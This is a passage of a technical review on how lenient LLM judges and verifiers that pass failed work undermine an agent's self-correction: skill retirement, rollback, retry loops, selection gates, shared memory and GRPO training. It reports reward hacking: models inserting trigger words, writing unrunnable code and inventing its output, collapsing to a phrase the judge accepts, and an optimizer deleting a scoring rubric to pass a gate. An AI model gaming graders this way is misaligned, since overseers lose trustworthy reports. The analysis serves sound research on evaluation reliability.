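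False passes also cause too many removals under the rule that Wang and colleagues recommend, which retires a skill when the model scores at least 0.8 without it. If the judge passes a third of the model's failures, a true score of 0.7 becomes a measured score of 0.8. In their data, the unsupported full marks raised scores near the threshold by about 0.1. They had set the cutoff at 0.8 to make sure that the model's true score without a retired skill was at least 0.7, so the inflation used up the whole margin.

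The table summarises how each kind of rule responds to false passes that are equally common with and without the skill.

| The agent retires a skill when | Example | Effect of false passes |
|---|---|---|
| success with it is at most 45% | *Ratchet* | Keeps bad skills, and every skill once α exceeds 0.45 |
| success with it is below 5% | *SkillMentor* | Keeps every skill once α exceeds 0.05 |
| the gain is below zero | Two-arm rules | Makes the same decisions, but needs more runs |
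| the gain is within 0.10 of zero | Rule audited by Wang and colleagues | Removes some useful skills |
| success without it is at least 80% | Wang and colleagues | Removes skills the model still needs |

### Skills that make failures look better

The advantage of comparing runs disappears if the skill changes α, the rate at which the judge passes failures. Suppose the judge always passes good work, and a skill lowers the true pass rate from 0.5 to 0.3 but makes failures more convincing, so that α rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The pass rate reported by the judge then rises from 0.55 to 0.65.

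| | Without the skill | With the skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| False-pass rate | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| Observed pass rate if α had stayed at 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.18 |

The skill does serious harm but appears to help. *Ratchet*'s rule would keep it because 0.65 is above 0.45, and a rule that requires a positive gain would keep it too. With α fixed at 0.10, both rules would retire it. The measured gain turns positive once α with the skill exceeds 0.36, so this can happen even with a judge that rejects most failures.

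Collecting more runs doesn't fix this either. *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* proves that its rule won't retire a skill whose contribution is above the threshold by at least a margin ε, if the estimated contribution is within ε of the true one. In the example, the estimate is off by 0.30 however many runs the agent collects, so ε would have to be at least 0.30 and the guarantee would cover very few skills.

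Correcting the scores with a known false-pass rate works only if that rate is right for each set of runs. Rearranging the formula for *q* gives a corrected pass rate of (*q* − α) / (1 − α − β). If an operator measures α = 0.10 on runs without the skill and applies it to both sets, the corrected rates are 0.50 without the skill and 0.61 with it. The harmful skill now seems to add 11 points, slightly more than before the correction. With α measured separately for each set, the formula returns the true rates, 0.50 and 0.30. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analyses this problem for comparisons between models and finds that sharing one calibration across the models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence.

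Several known weaknesses of judges could produce such a skill. In the computer-use test, two-thirds of all judge errors, and at least 48% of each judge's errors, were incomplete tasks accepted as successes. A skill that leads the agent to stop early and announce that it has finished would produce the failures that judges miss most. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) lists preferences for plausible, long or self-generated outputs as systematic judge biases, and a skill can easily encourage plausible or long outputs. It also cites a self-play experiment in which the judge learned to accept wrong outputs that judges from other model families also accepted. A second judge might therefore fail to expose the skill.

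These biases exist, but that doesn't establish how often a skill triggers them. Many skills concern content, such as which edge cases to check in a program, and have no obvious effect on how convincing a failed attempt looks. Skills for writing reports are more likely to trigger the biases because they often cover presentation as well as substance.

### The *Blind Curator* experiment

In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether false passes disable retirement in a running agent. They took a deterministic grader's verdicts and deliberately changed some of them. Since they knew the correct verdict each time, they could attribute a change in the agent's behaviour to the injected errors. Replacing the grader with an LLM judge would not have allowed this, because the two differ in many ways besides leniency. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar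 precaution in its noisy-feedback experiments. The model that decides which skills to promote receives only the noisy outcomes, and the researchers keep the true ones for later diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues mainly tested report writing, and repeated the test on code generation to check that the result did not depend on reports. They also analysed mathematically how a corrupted reward affects the retirement of skills.

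Wang and colleagues found a sharp threshold for false-pass bias, which matches the calculations for *Ratchet*'s rule. They also interpret the result as applying to rules that use successes minus failures. But the calculations suggest a limit to the finding that symmetric errors leave retirement intact. At a noise level of 0.4, *Ratchet*'s rule would keep every skill that succeeds more than 25% of the time.

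Zhang and colleagues conclude that retirement failed in both domains and at different failure rates, and that it worked only with verifier-like graders that gave almost no false passes. The calculations, however, imply that with α = 0.2, *Ratchet*'s rule should still retire a skill that never works, because the limit on α for such a skill is 0.45. The two results are compatible if most bad skills in the testbed succeeded almost 45% of the time, since the limit for those is close to zero, or if the graders were either very strict or very lenient, with few in between. An operator therefore needs to know how bad the agent's skills typically are before deciding how much leniency is acceptable.

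### Retirement and cap eviction

Cap eviction keeps removing skills from a full library even after retirement has stopped. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted the two kinds of removal separately and found the failure in the retirement count.

The *Ratchet* experiment shows why a combined count of removals would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues report that in the default condition the agent wrote about 152 skills, and the cap allowed only 50 to stay active. Most of the other hundred had to be removed whatever the retirement rule did, so the total number of removals depends mainly on how many skills the agent writes and hardly at all on whether the judge notices failures.

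Cap eviction can partly replace retirement. If the judge is equally lenient towards every skill, the observed pass rates keep their order, and with enough trials the agent evicts the worst skill. But eviction starts only when the library is full, and it removes one skill for each new one added. If all 50 skills are harmful, the agent keeps 49 of them each time.

The agent can also evict skills in the wrong order when leniency differs between them. A bad skill with *p* = 0.30 and α = 0.6 has an observed pass rate of 0.72, while a better one with *p* = 0.65 and α = 0.1 has 0.685, so the agent would evict the better skill first.

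### Why output quality mostly held steady

In *The Blind Curator*, output quality fell only where the false passes also hid too many of the failures the agent uses to write new skills.

*Ratchet*'s published settings suggest why retirement can stop while the agent continues to write skills. The model writes a new skill only if at least three reported failures from the last six rounds are of the same kind. Suppose one kind of failure occurs six times in those rounds and the judge wrongly passes each one independently with probability α. The chance that at least three are reported is 93% at α = 0.3, 46% at α = 0.6 and 10% at α = 0.8. At α = 0.3, the agent can no longer retire a skill with *p* = 0.25, but it can still write new skills almost as usual.

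The frequency of failures also matters. If the same kind of failure occurs 20 times in six rounds, the agent still has a 79% chance of receiving three reports at α = 0.8. An agent that fails rarely may therefore stop writing skills at a much lower α than one that fails often, because it runs out of reports to work from. These figures illustrate Zhang and colleagues' explanation, but they come from *Ratchet*'s settings, not from the report-writing experiment.

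It is less clear why quality held steady in the other cases. Cap eviction may have removed some of the bad skills that retirement missed, and the model that chooses a skill for each task may have passed over others. The library may also have contained few harmful skills during the experiment, leaving little for retirement to remove. The explanation matters for safety because an agent that avoids its bad skills still has some protection, whereas one that hasn't yet acquired a harmful skill has none.

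### Injected and natural errors

Injecting errors makes the causal claim convincing, but the injected errors may not closely resemble a real judge's mistakes. When errors are injected at a fixed rate, every failure is equally likely to be misjudged, whereas *Competence, Not Accuracy* finds that natural errors cluster on tasks the judge can't solve itself.

Clustering means that an average α can be misleading. Suppose a judge has an average false-pass rate of 0.15 but passes 60% of the failures caused by the figure-inventing skill. If that skill has *p* = 0.30, using the average gives an expected observed pass rate of 0.405, low enough for retirement. The actual observed rate is 0.72, so the agent keeps the skill while still retiring other bad ones. With a real judge, retirement may therefore fail one skill at a time instead of stopping for all skills at a single threshold. That would be harder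 to notice, because the log would still contain retirements.

But false passes can do less damage when they are clustered on a few hard tasks, because the records of skills used on other tasks stay accurate. The injected-error experiment shows that false passes are enough to stop retirement. How often deployed judges reach that point depends on where their errors fall. *The Blind Curator* proposes testing the judge before deployment with a defect-injection audit, which measures how many planted faults it passes.

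The evidence also covers only two domains, report writing and code generation, and the same seven people, at Amazon Web Services and HSBC, wrote both *Ratchet* and *The Blind Curator*. Wang and colleagues, who work elsewhere, cite the finding but did not include *Ratchet*'s rule in their own tests. The threshold does not depend on replication, since it follows from the arithmetic of any rule with a fixed cutoff. But other researchers need to test whether the failure occurs across domains and whether output quality usually holds steady while it happens.

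## Which other corrections fail when the same judge is wrong?

Besides retiring skills, a learning agent can correct itself by writing new guidance from its failures, returning to an earlier version, retrying a task, or rejecting a change that makes it worse. A judge that passes failures weakens all of these corrections, but some fail at lower levels of leniency than others. The agent retires a skill when its pass rate is below a cutoff, writes guidance after a number of reported failures, returns to an earlier version when the score falls, retries a task based on a single verdict, and rejects a change by comparing two versions.

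### Learning from failures

The *Ratchet* agent writes a new skill only after three reported failures of the same kind within six rounds. If a lenient judge replaced the unit tests, any failure it passed would get no diagnosis and would not count towards the three.

The table shows how this affects an agent that makes the same mistake ten times in every six rounds, assuming that the judge's errors are independent. A run of 96 rounds contains 16 of these six-round periods.

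| α | Chance of three reports in six rounds | Chance of this happening at least once in 96 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | over 99% |
| 0.90 | 7% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 17% |

Leniency therefore delays a new skill more often than it prevents one, because each new period gives the agent another chance to collect three reports. Once α is above the limit, however, a longer record only makes retirement less likely.

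The delay can become permanent if the judge repeats its mistakes. The computer-use judges mostly gave the same verdict when they reassessed a run, and a judge that accepts one invented figure will probably accept the next. Suppose α is 0.95 for invented figures and 0.10 for missing sections. The agent soon writes a skill about missing sections but hardly ever one about invented figures. Its library keeps growing, so it appears to be learning normally.

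*ReasoningBank* (2025) offers some evidence that the loss can be small. It describes an agent that stores lessons from past runs, with an LLM judge deciding which runs succeeded. On a set of online shopping tasks, the agent scored 46.5 when it learned only from successes and 49.7 when it also learned from failures. The method also held up when the researchers simulated judges of different accuracy.

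But accuracy counts both false passes and false fails, so this test doesn't isolate leniency. The gap of about three points also reflects only what an agent loses by ignoring failures. When a judge passes a failed run, the agent doesn't learn from the failure and also stores the run as a success to imitate.

### Rollback

*Ratchet*'s rollback rule triggers when the score stays more than ten points below its best for five rounds. A judge with constant error rates multiplies the true fall in score by 1 − α − β, the same factor by which it shrinks a skill's gain. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a true fall of 15 points is measured as 7.5 points, which is too small to trigger a rollback.

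| α, with β = 0 | True fall needed to trigger a rollback |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points |
| 0.3 | 14 points |
| 0.5 | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 50 points |

At the end of the coding experiment, the agent solved about 58% of the held-out tasks. With α = 0.8, its true success rate would have to drop to about 8% before the rule acted. As a judge becomes more lenient, it therefore hides gradual decline before it hides sudden collapse.

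The rule is more sensitive than the table suggests, because luck inflates the best of many scores. In the coding experiment, the peak averaged 65.8%, about seven points above the average for the last ten rounds. A further fall of three points would have put a typical round below the trigger, although the agent would still have had to stay there for five rounds to be rolled back. Leniency shrinks real falls more than it shrinks this noise, so luck would play a larger part in any remaining rollbacks.

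Rollback can also restore the wrong version if the judge is more lenient towards some libraries than others. Suppose an early library has a true success rate of 50%, but its skills make failures look convincing, so α is 0.5 and the observed rate is 75%. A later library succeeds 60% of the time with α = 0.1, so its observed rate is 64%. The score falls 11 points, and after five such rounds the agent returns to the worse library. An operator who saw the rollback in the log would assume it had fixed something.

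These figures are calculations from *Ratchet*'s published settings, not measurements by Zhang and colleagues.

### Retry and reflection

A retry loop depends on a single verdict. If the judge passes a wrong answer, the agent submits it without retrying, so even a few false passes cause some damage.

An early example is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a method applied to GPT-4. The agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an answer or the agent runs out of attempts. For programming tasks, the agent writes up to six unit tests and uses them as the evaluator.

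The method helped on one set of Python problems, HumanEval, but not on another, MBPP. The last row is a rough estimate from the other figures, given as a range because the published error rates could be for either the first or the final programs.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Accuracy with Reflexion | 91.0% | 77.1% |
| Programs that passed the agent's tests but were wrong | 1.4% | 16.3% |
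| Programs that failed the agent's tests but were right | 40% | 59% |
| Estimated α | 5–14% | 52–70% |

Shinn and colleagues attribute the poor result on MBPP to its false-positive rate of 16.3%. This is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, so it differs from α, the share of wrong programs that were accepted. Because most first programs were correct, a rate of 16.3% implies that the tests accepted at least half of the wrong ones.

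False passes explain why the method gained so little on MBPP, but not why accuracy fell below the starting level. When a wrong first program passes the tests, the agent submits it, just as it would have without the loop. The three-point drop must have another cause, such as chance or correct programs that the agent broke after they failed a faulty test. Shinn and colleagues consider false fails less harmful because the agent may notice that the test is wrong and keep its code. But most of the programs that failed the tests on MBPP were correct, so the agent had many chances to break working code.

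Current agents still miss many of their own errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents, each on 89 tasks with three runs per task. They found the point where an agent first had a complete solution, replayed its actions up to that point in a fresh environment, and ran the official tests to compare the results with the agent's own check.

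The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs where they had a complete solution. On average, they caught 61% of wrong solutions and repaired about half of those they caught.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
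| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

When an agent's check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time, compared with 32% for first solutions overall. Finding no error is therefore a weak reason to stop working. Reports of an error were much more reliable, at 93%.

The stronger models caught a smaller share of their errors, possibly because they had already avoided the obvious ones, but they were much better at repairing the ones they caught. By a rough calculation from the per-model figures, errors that the agent caught but couldn't repair account for nearly two-thirds of Qwen3.5-9B's final failures and less than a third of GPT-5.5's. Most of GPT-5.5's other failures are probably errors that its checks never caught.

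The detection rates in this experiment are approximate because language models classified the outcome of each check. On 20 runs with human-corrected labels, the models got all the labels right only 77–87% of the time. The verdicts on whether a solution was correct are more reliable because they came from the official tests.

Models sometimes miss errors they could have found. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) presented agents with the same false claims, either within their own reasoning or as messages from an outside source. The agents explicitly rejected the claims more often when the source was external. When a false claim appeared in their own reasoning, they often worked out the right answer without flagging the mistake. A retry loop that waits for the agent to report an error would miss these cases.

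*ReFlect* (2026) reports much worse figures, with false-positive rates of 76–98% across nine ways of checking an answer. These can't be ordinary false-pass rates, because one of the nine checks compared answers with the known solution and should never accept a wrong answer. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a judge ends a retry loop too early.

A stricter judge doesn't always improve a retry loop, because repair can also break correct answers. Suppose the current answer is right with probability *b*. If repair fixes a wrong answer with probability *r* and breaks a right one with probability *d*, another round changes the expected accuracy by

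(1 − *b*)*r* − *bd*

This is positive only if *b* is below *r* / (*r* + *d*). *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derived this rule and measured the break-even point for small models on school mathematics problems. It was 0.95 under favourable conditions and 0.29 in a stress test with a mismatched prompt.

Under the favourable conditions, putting every answer through five rounds of repair, whatever the judge's verdict, raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. In the stress test, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. On 55% of the stress-test problems, repair turned a correct answer into a wrong one at some point, and the judge accepted about a quarter of these wrong answers by majority vote. A lenient judge that accepted every first answer would have kept accuracy at 70.0%.

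*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem with models that check their own answers. At every level of strictness tested, the checks broke a larger share of the correct answers than they fixed of the wrong ones. Stricter checks caught more errors but also rejected more correct work.

How much harm a false pass does in a retry loop therefore depends on how well the agent repairs its work. A model that breaks more than it fixes loses little by stopping early. GPT-5.5 repaired three-quarters of the errors it caught, so each error it missed may be a lost chance to succeed, though those errors could be harder to repair than the ones it caught.

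### Selection gates

A selection gate compares a changed version of an agent with the current one and keeps whichever scores better. It corrects the agent by rejecting harmful changes, so it fails when a harmful change raises the score.

Vansh Wahi's September 2026 field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes such failures in PROCTOR and its prototypes. PROCTOR improves other agents by rewriting their prompts. One model diagnoses failed cases, another drafts a small edit, and a third, the Teacher, grades the edit. None of the three can use tools. A separate orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved edits. Wahi used ten test suites, nine on contracts and compliance and one on code quality.

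A simpler loop tunes an LLM judge to agree with reference scores. The judge rates code from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrites its instructions and keeps the version with the smallest average error. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then wrote prose without ratings. The program that read its output couldn't find a score, so it silently entered a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the version with no rubric.

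A constant score can have a lower average error than a biased judge, even when the judge's ratings carry useful information. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge can tell the best program from the worst, but its average error is 1.5. Rating every program 3 gives an average error of 0.5, although it doesn't distinguish between them.

Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the change, but the paper's list of automatic rejections also includes this incident. It is unclear whether the automatic checks helped stop the change.

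The other case began with wrong labels. A data pipeline converted human contract reviewers' comments into labels by searching for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, it marked the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labeled "compliant". The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt to prevent further alarms.

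For agreements with an inverted label, the judge fails every correct answer and passes every wrong one, so α and β are both 1. The factor 1 − α − β is then −1, which reverses the sign of every measured change in performance. The gate therefore counts each loss of ability on these agreements as an equally large gain. Leniency alone doesn't reverse the sign when it is the same for both versions.

Faults in the scoring program can also block good changes. In another of Wahi's examples, an edit asked the agent to return a list of findings. The agent's answers were correct, but the scoring program expected a different format and crashed. Depending on the setup, the crash either stopped the run or gave the edit a score of 0%, so the system undid it. An operator is more likely to notice a crash or a score of zero than a small improvement from 0.96 to 0.92.

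These examples show that the failures can happen, but not how common they are. They come from one author's account of internal systems that other researchers can't inspect. All the models belonged to one family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi ran each evaluation once. A model even assigned the reference scores for code quality in 39 of the 54 code directories, after calibration against human ratings of the other 15.

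### Shared memory

If several agents share a memory, a judge's errors could also affect agents it never evaluates. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested this with one agent that filled a memory and another that read from it.

The first agent wrote four candidate answers to each open-ended question, and an evaluator chose one to store in memory. One evaluator was deliberately biased towards either longer answers or phrases that signal authority, such as "studies show". A clean evaluator filled a separate memory for comparison. The second agent then answered new questions using answers retrieved from one of the two memories. Liu measured the distance between the second agent's scores in the two conditions, where zero meant that the biased memory had made no difference.

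| Bias | Model and treatment of the memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeepSeek V4-Chat, no information lost in storage | 13.18 (95% interval 9.05–21.10) |
| Length | DeepSeek V4-Chat, memory summarised by a language model | 2.03 (0.10–3.30) |
| Length | DeepSeek V4-Pro, no information lost in storage | 0.00 |
| Length | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no information lost in storage, one run | 0.00 |
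| Authority | 15 controlled runs | 0.00 |

Length bias spread through the memory of one older model, and summarising the stored answers removed most of the effect. The bias did not spread with either of the newer models. The paper's abstract gives a distance of 11.45 for authority bias, but that figure comes from a single exploratory run, and the 15 controlled runs did not reproduce it.

Liu also varied the share of biased memories. For length bias, the distance rose from 1.2 with a fifth of the memories biased to 9.7 with all of them biased. Liu concludes that there is no observed safe threshold. This result applies only to the older model, and a measurable change in length doesn't necessarily make an answer worse.

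Even the positive result is hard to interpret. The biased evaluator's chosen answers averaged 298 words and the clean evaluator's 290, a small difference to produce such a large effect. The distance for a fully biased memory also varies across the paper's experiments, from 6.82 to 13.18.

The exact zeros are also suspicious because Liu reports using a temperature of zero throughout, a setting at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If the four candidates were nearly identical, both evaluators would store the same answers, and the biased evaluator's memory would have no bias to pass on. The newer models may therefore be resistant to the bias, or the experiment may not have exposed them to it.

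The experiment is also more about the style of answers than their correctness. Liu did not store failed work that a judge had passed, or test whether a second agent with a sound evaluator would eventually remove it.

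## What happens when the agent's weights are trained on wrong verdicts?

The agents discussed so far keep the model's weights fixed. Others learn by updating the weights, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes an answer more likely after a good verdict and less likely after a bad one. Making failed answers less likely is also a corrective mechanism, and it too depends on the evaluator giving those answers bad verdicts.

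In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the evaluator is an automatic verifier such as a set of unit tests, an answer checker or an LLM judge. It gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

### How group-based training uses verdicts

A standard algorithm for this kind of training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same problem. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break each round into four steps:

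1. Sampling: the model writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. Scoring: the verifier passes or fails each answer.
3. Comparison: the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Update: training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

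If four of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of +1 and each failing answer gets −1. If seven pass, each passing answer gets only +0.38 and the failing one gets −2.65. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then contribute nothing to the update, which can come only from an optional penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

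Correct verdicts can produce such groups too. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that when the model solves a problem 10% of the time and writes 16 answers, almost one group in five contains no success. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) explains that training also stalls on problems the model has nearly mastered, because almost every answer passes. A lenient judge can make a half-learned problem look mastered by passing wrong answers as well.

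Suppose the model gets a problem right half the time (*p* = 0.5) and writes eight answers, and the judge never marks a correct answer wrong. The table shows how often all eight verdicts are the same, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

| False-pass rate α | Observed pass rate *q* | Groups that give no update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 66% |
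| 0.95 | 0.975 | 82% |

At α = 0.9, about a third of the groups still produce an update, and every failure reported in them is real. The training signal therefore favors right answers, but only weakly. The average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by 0.25, compared with 1.86 under a perfect grader.

Some training methods discard groups with identical rewards, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies as the distinguishing feature of the variant DAPO. In one training run for a model that assesses image quality, *MR-IQA-2* (2026) found identical rewards in 15.75% of GRPO groups. DAPO replaced those groups with new samples and brought the share to zero, but it needed 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more training time. In the example with α = 0.9, DAPO would have to sample about three groups for each one it could use.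 This resampling would hide the missing updates without recovering any of the failures that the judge passed.

The share of groups without an update is also a poor measure of leniency, because leniency can lower it on hard problems. When the model succeeds only 10% of the time, a perfect grader gives identical verdicts, and so no update, in 43% of groups of eight, almost always because all eight answers are wrong. With α = 0.3, the share drops to 2.5%. Training then looks more productive, even though about 41% of all groups now produce an update without containing a correct answer.

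### Errors that are independent of the answer

The effect of these extra updates depends on which wrong answers the judge passes. If it passes them at random, the updates favour no particular kind of wrong answer and mostly cancel out. What remains is the difference between the chance that a right answer passes and the chance that a wrong one does:

(1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β

Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning depends on Youden's index, 1 − α − β. If the index is positive, correct answers become more common. If it is zero, right and wrong answers are equally likely to pass, so the verdicts carry no information and the model drifts. If it is negative, wrong answers pass more often than right ones and training makes the model worse.

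Leniency alone therefore doesn't stop this kind of learning, since 1 − α stays positive until the judge passes everything. An α of 0.45 is enough to stop *Ratchet*'s rule from retiring skills, but it leaves 55% of the learning signal before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the group average cancels leniency that applies equally to all answers, much as comparing runs with and without a skill does.

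Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting verdicts while they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python. Accuracy improved when α + β was below 1 and fell when it was above. Their theory also predicts that noise only slows learning, so a noisy run should eventually catch up with a clean one. The experiments support this less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the final scores for runs in which α + β was 0.7. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with clean verdicts.

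Results from other experiments with random errors vary widely. In work the survey covers, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where α + β = 1, the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on code with deliberately corrupted test results. According to the survey, corrupting up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points, while corrupting 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0–4.7 points.

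A well-known result seems to contradict the condition α + β = 1. Rewards assigned at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers still disagree about the reason. The algorithm's limits on the size of updates may have amplified habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark during its original training. The gain mostly did not appear in Llama and OLMo models. This matters for the whole literature because, of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

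If the errors are random and their rates are known, the algorithm can compensate. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections, one of which needs only an estimate of β. With real verifiers, the corrections added 1.2–2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. But the survey also cites a test where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, and this correction failed there even with the true error rates.

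### Errors tied to a type of answer

For most real verifiers, α + β is far from 1. An LLM verifier in the survey passed 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and failed 16.2% of right ones, so about half of the signal would remain if the errors were random. Passing a particular type of wrong answer is more dangerous, because training then makes that type more common.

Suppose a group of eight reports contains two good ones, two bad ones with confident summaries, and four other bad ones. The judge passes the good reports and the bad ones with confident summaries. All four passes have an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the two bad reports as much as the two good ones. As the model writes more bad reports with confident summaries, α rises, although the judge hasn't changed.

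In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models for up to 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a verifier that was always right and added one specific fault to it at a time. With correct verdicts, the models improved from about 20% to about 90%.

One faulty verifier accepted answers that were close to the correct number. As the model got better at approximating, the verifier's false-pass rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then passed, so few groups produced an update. Accuracy stopped improving because the model no longer received the failing verdicts it needed to learn to give exact answers.

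Other verifiers passed any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with correct verdicts. With "Certainly", the model added the word to its usual reasoning, which could still reach a correct answer. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output instead of doing the calculation.

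Egashira and colleagues measure this difference as a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the answers that contain the pattern, computed from correct verdicts. A positive value means that these answers tend to be better than the rest of their group. Rewarding a common pattern made accuracy collapse if the pattern's conditional advantage was negative, and usually made accuracy level off if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

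The initial false-pass rate is a poor predictor of the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues made the approximate verifier stricter by accepting near misses on only one side of the correct number, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage. The one-sided error probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false fails were less harmful because a model can learn to avoid them, whereas it has no incentive to avoid wrong answers that pass. One verifier failed every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repetitive words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

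LLM judges have shown the same weakness in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a run by Yulai Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The survey concludes that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

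### False passes in a real test suite

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined errors that already existed in a widely used set of unit tests. (This is not the Zhang who led the work on *Ratchet*.) The original MBPP benchmark has about three tests per programming task, and a wrong program that passes them will pass every time. MBPP+, the version used in *Ratchet*'s coding experiment, adds about 105 tests per task.

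Zhang trained one set of models on the original, "leaky" tests and another on the extra tests alone. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks, the GRPO settings and the 400 training steps. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs per test suite. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before seeing the results, and then repeated it with two other small models.

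The leaky tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but made almost no difference to performance on 292 new tasks. Models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on those tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand to accept a loss below 1.5 points, which is a generous margin because training improved the main model by only 2–3 points on new tasks from the same benchmark.

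Some programs failed the extra tests only because those tests were faulty. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs in the main experiment that the leaky tests had rewarded but that failed the extra tests, and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. The estimate also depends on the rules for attributing a failure to the tests rather than the program. It started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang found more failures caused by faulty tests.

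### Did training learn these errors?

The share of rewarded programs that were false passes stayed roughly flat during the main experiment, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It was also flat in a second model and fell slightly in the third. If the models had learned to exploit the leaky tests, the share should have risen.

Zhang then sampled programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the leaky tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks with persistent false passes, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as it was after training. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests selected for mistakes the models already made rather than introducing new ones.

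The agent had an opportunity to learn them. In 12–14% of the groups with at least one pass, every program that passed the leaky tests failed the extra ones, so all of the positive advantage went to suspect programs. Missing updates don't explain the lack of growth either. On the leakiest tasks, 77% of groups contained both passes and failures, though Zhang had expected mostly identical verdicts.

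A more likely reason is that the errors had little in common. On the task with the most persistent false passes, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a word such as "python" worked on every problem, whereas a gap in one task's unit tests only lets through programs for that task whose mistakes fall in the gap.

Zhang also ran new 800-step experiments with the two additional models and again found no growth. The evidence is good for deepseek-coder-1.3b, but the Llama-3.2-1B experiment would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points. None of the runs tests whether larger models, longer tasks or an LLM judge would give the same result. A judge that favours confident writing does so on every report, so its error is easier to learn than a gap in a test suite.

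### Predicting false passes before training

Using a static audit, which requires no training, Zhang could predict which tasks would produce false passes. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones.

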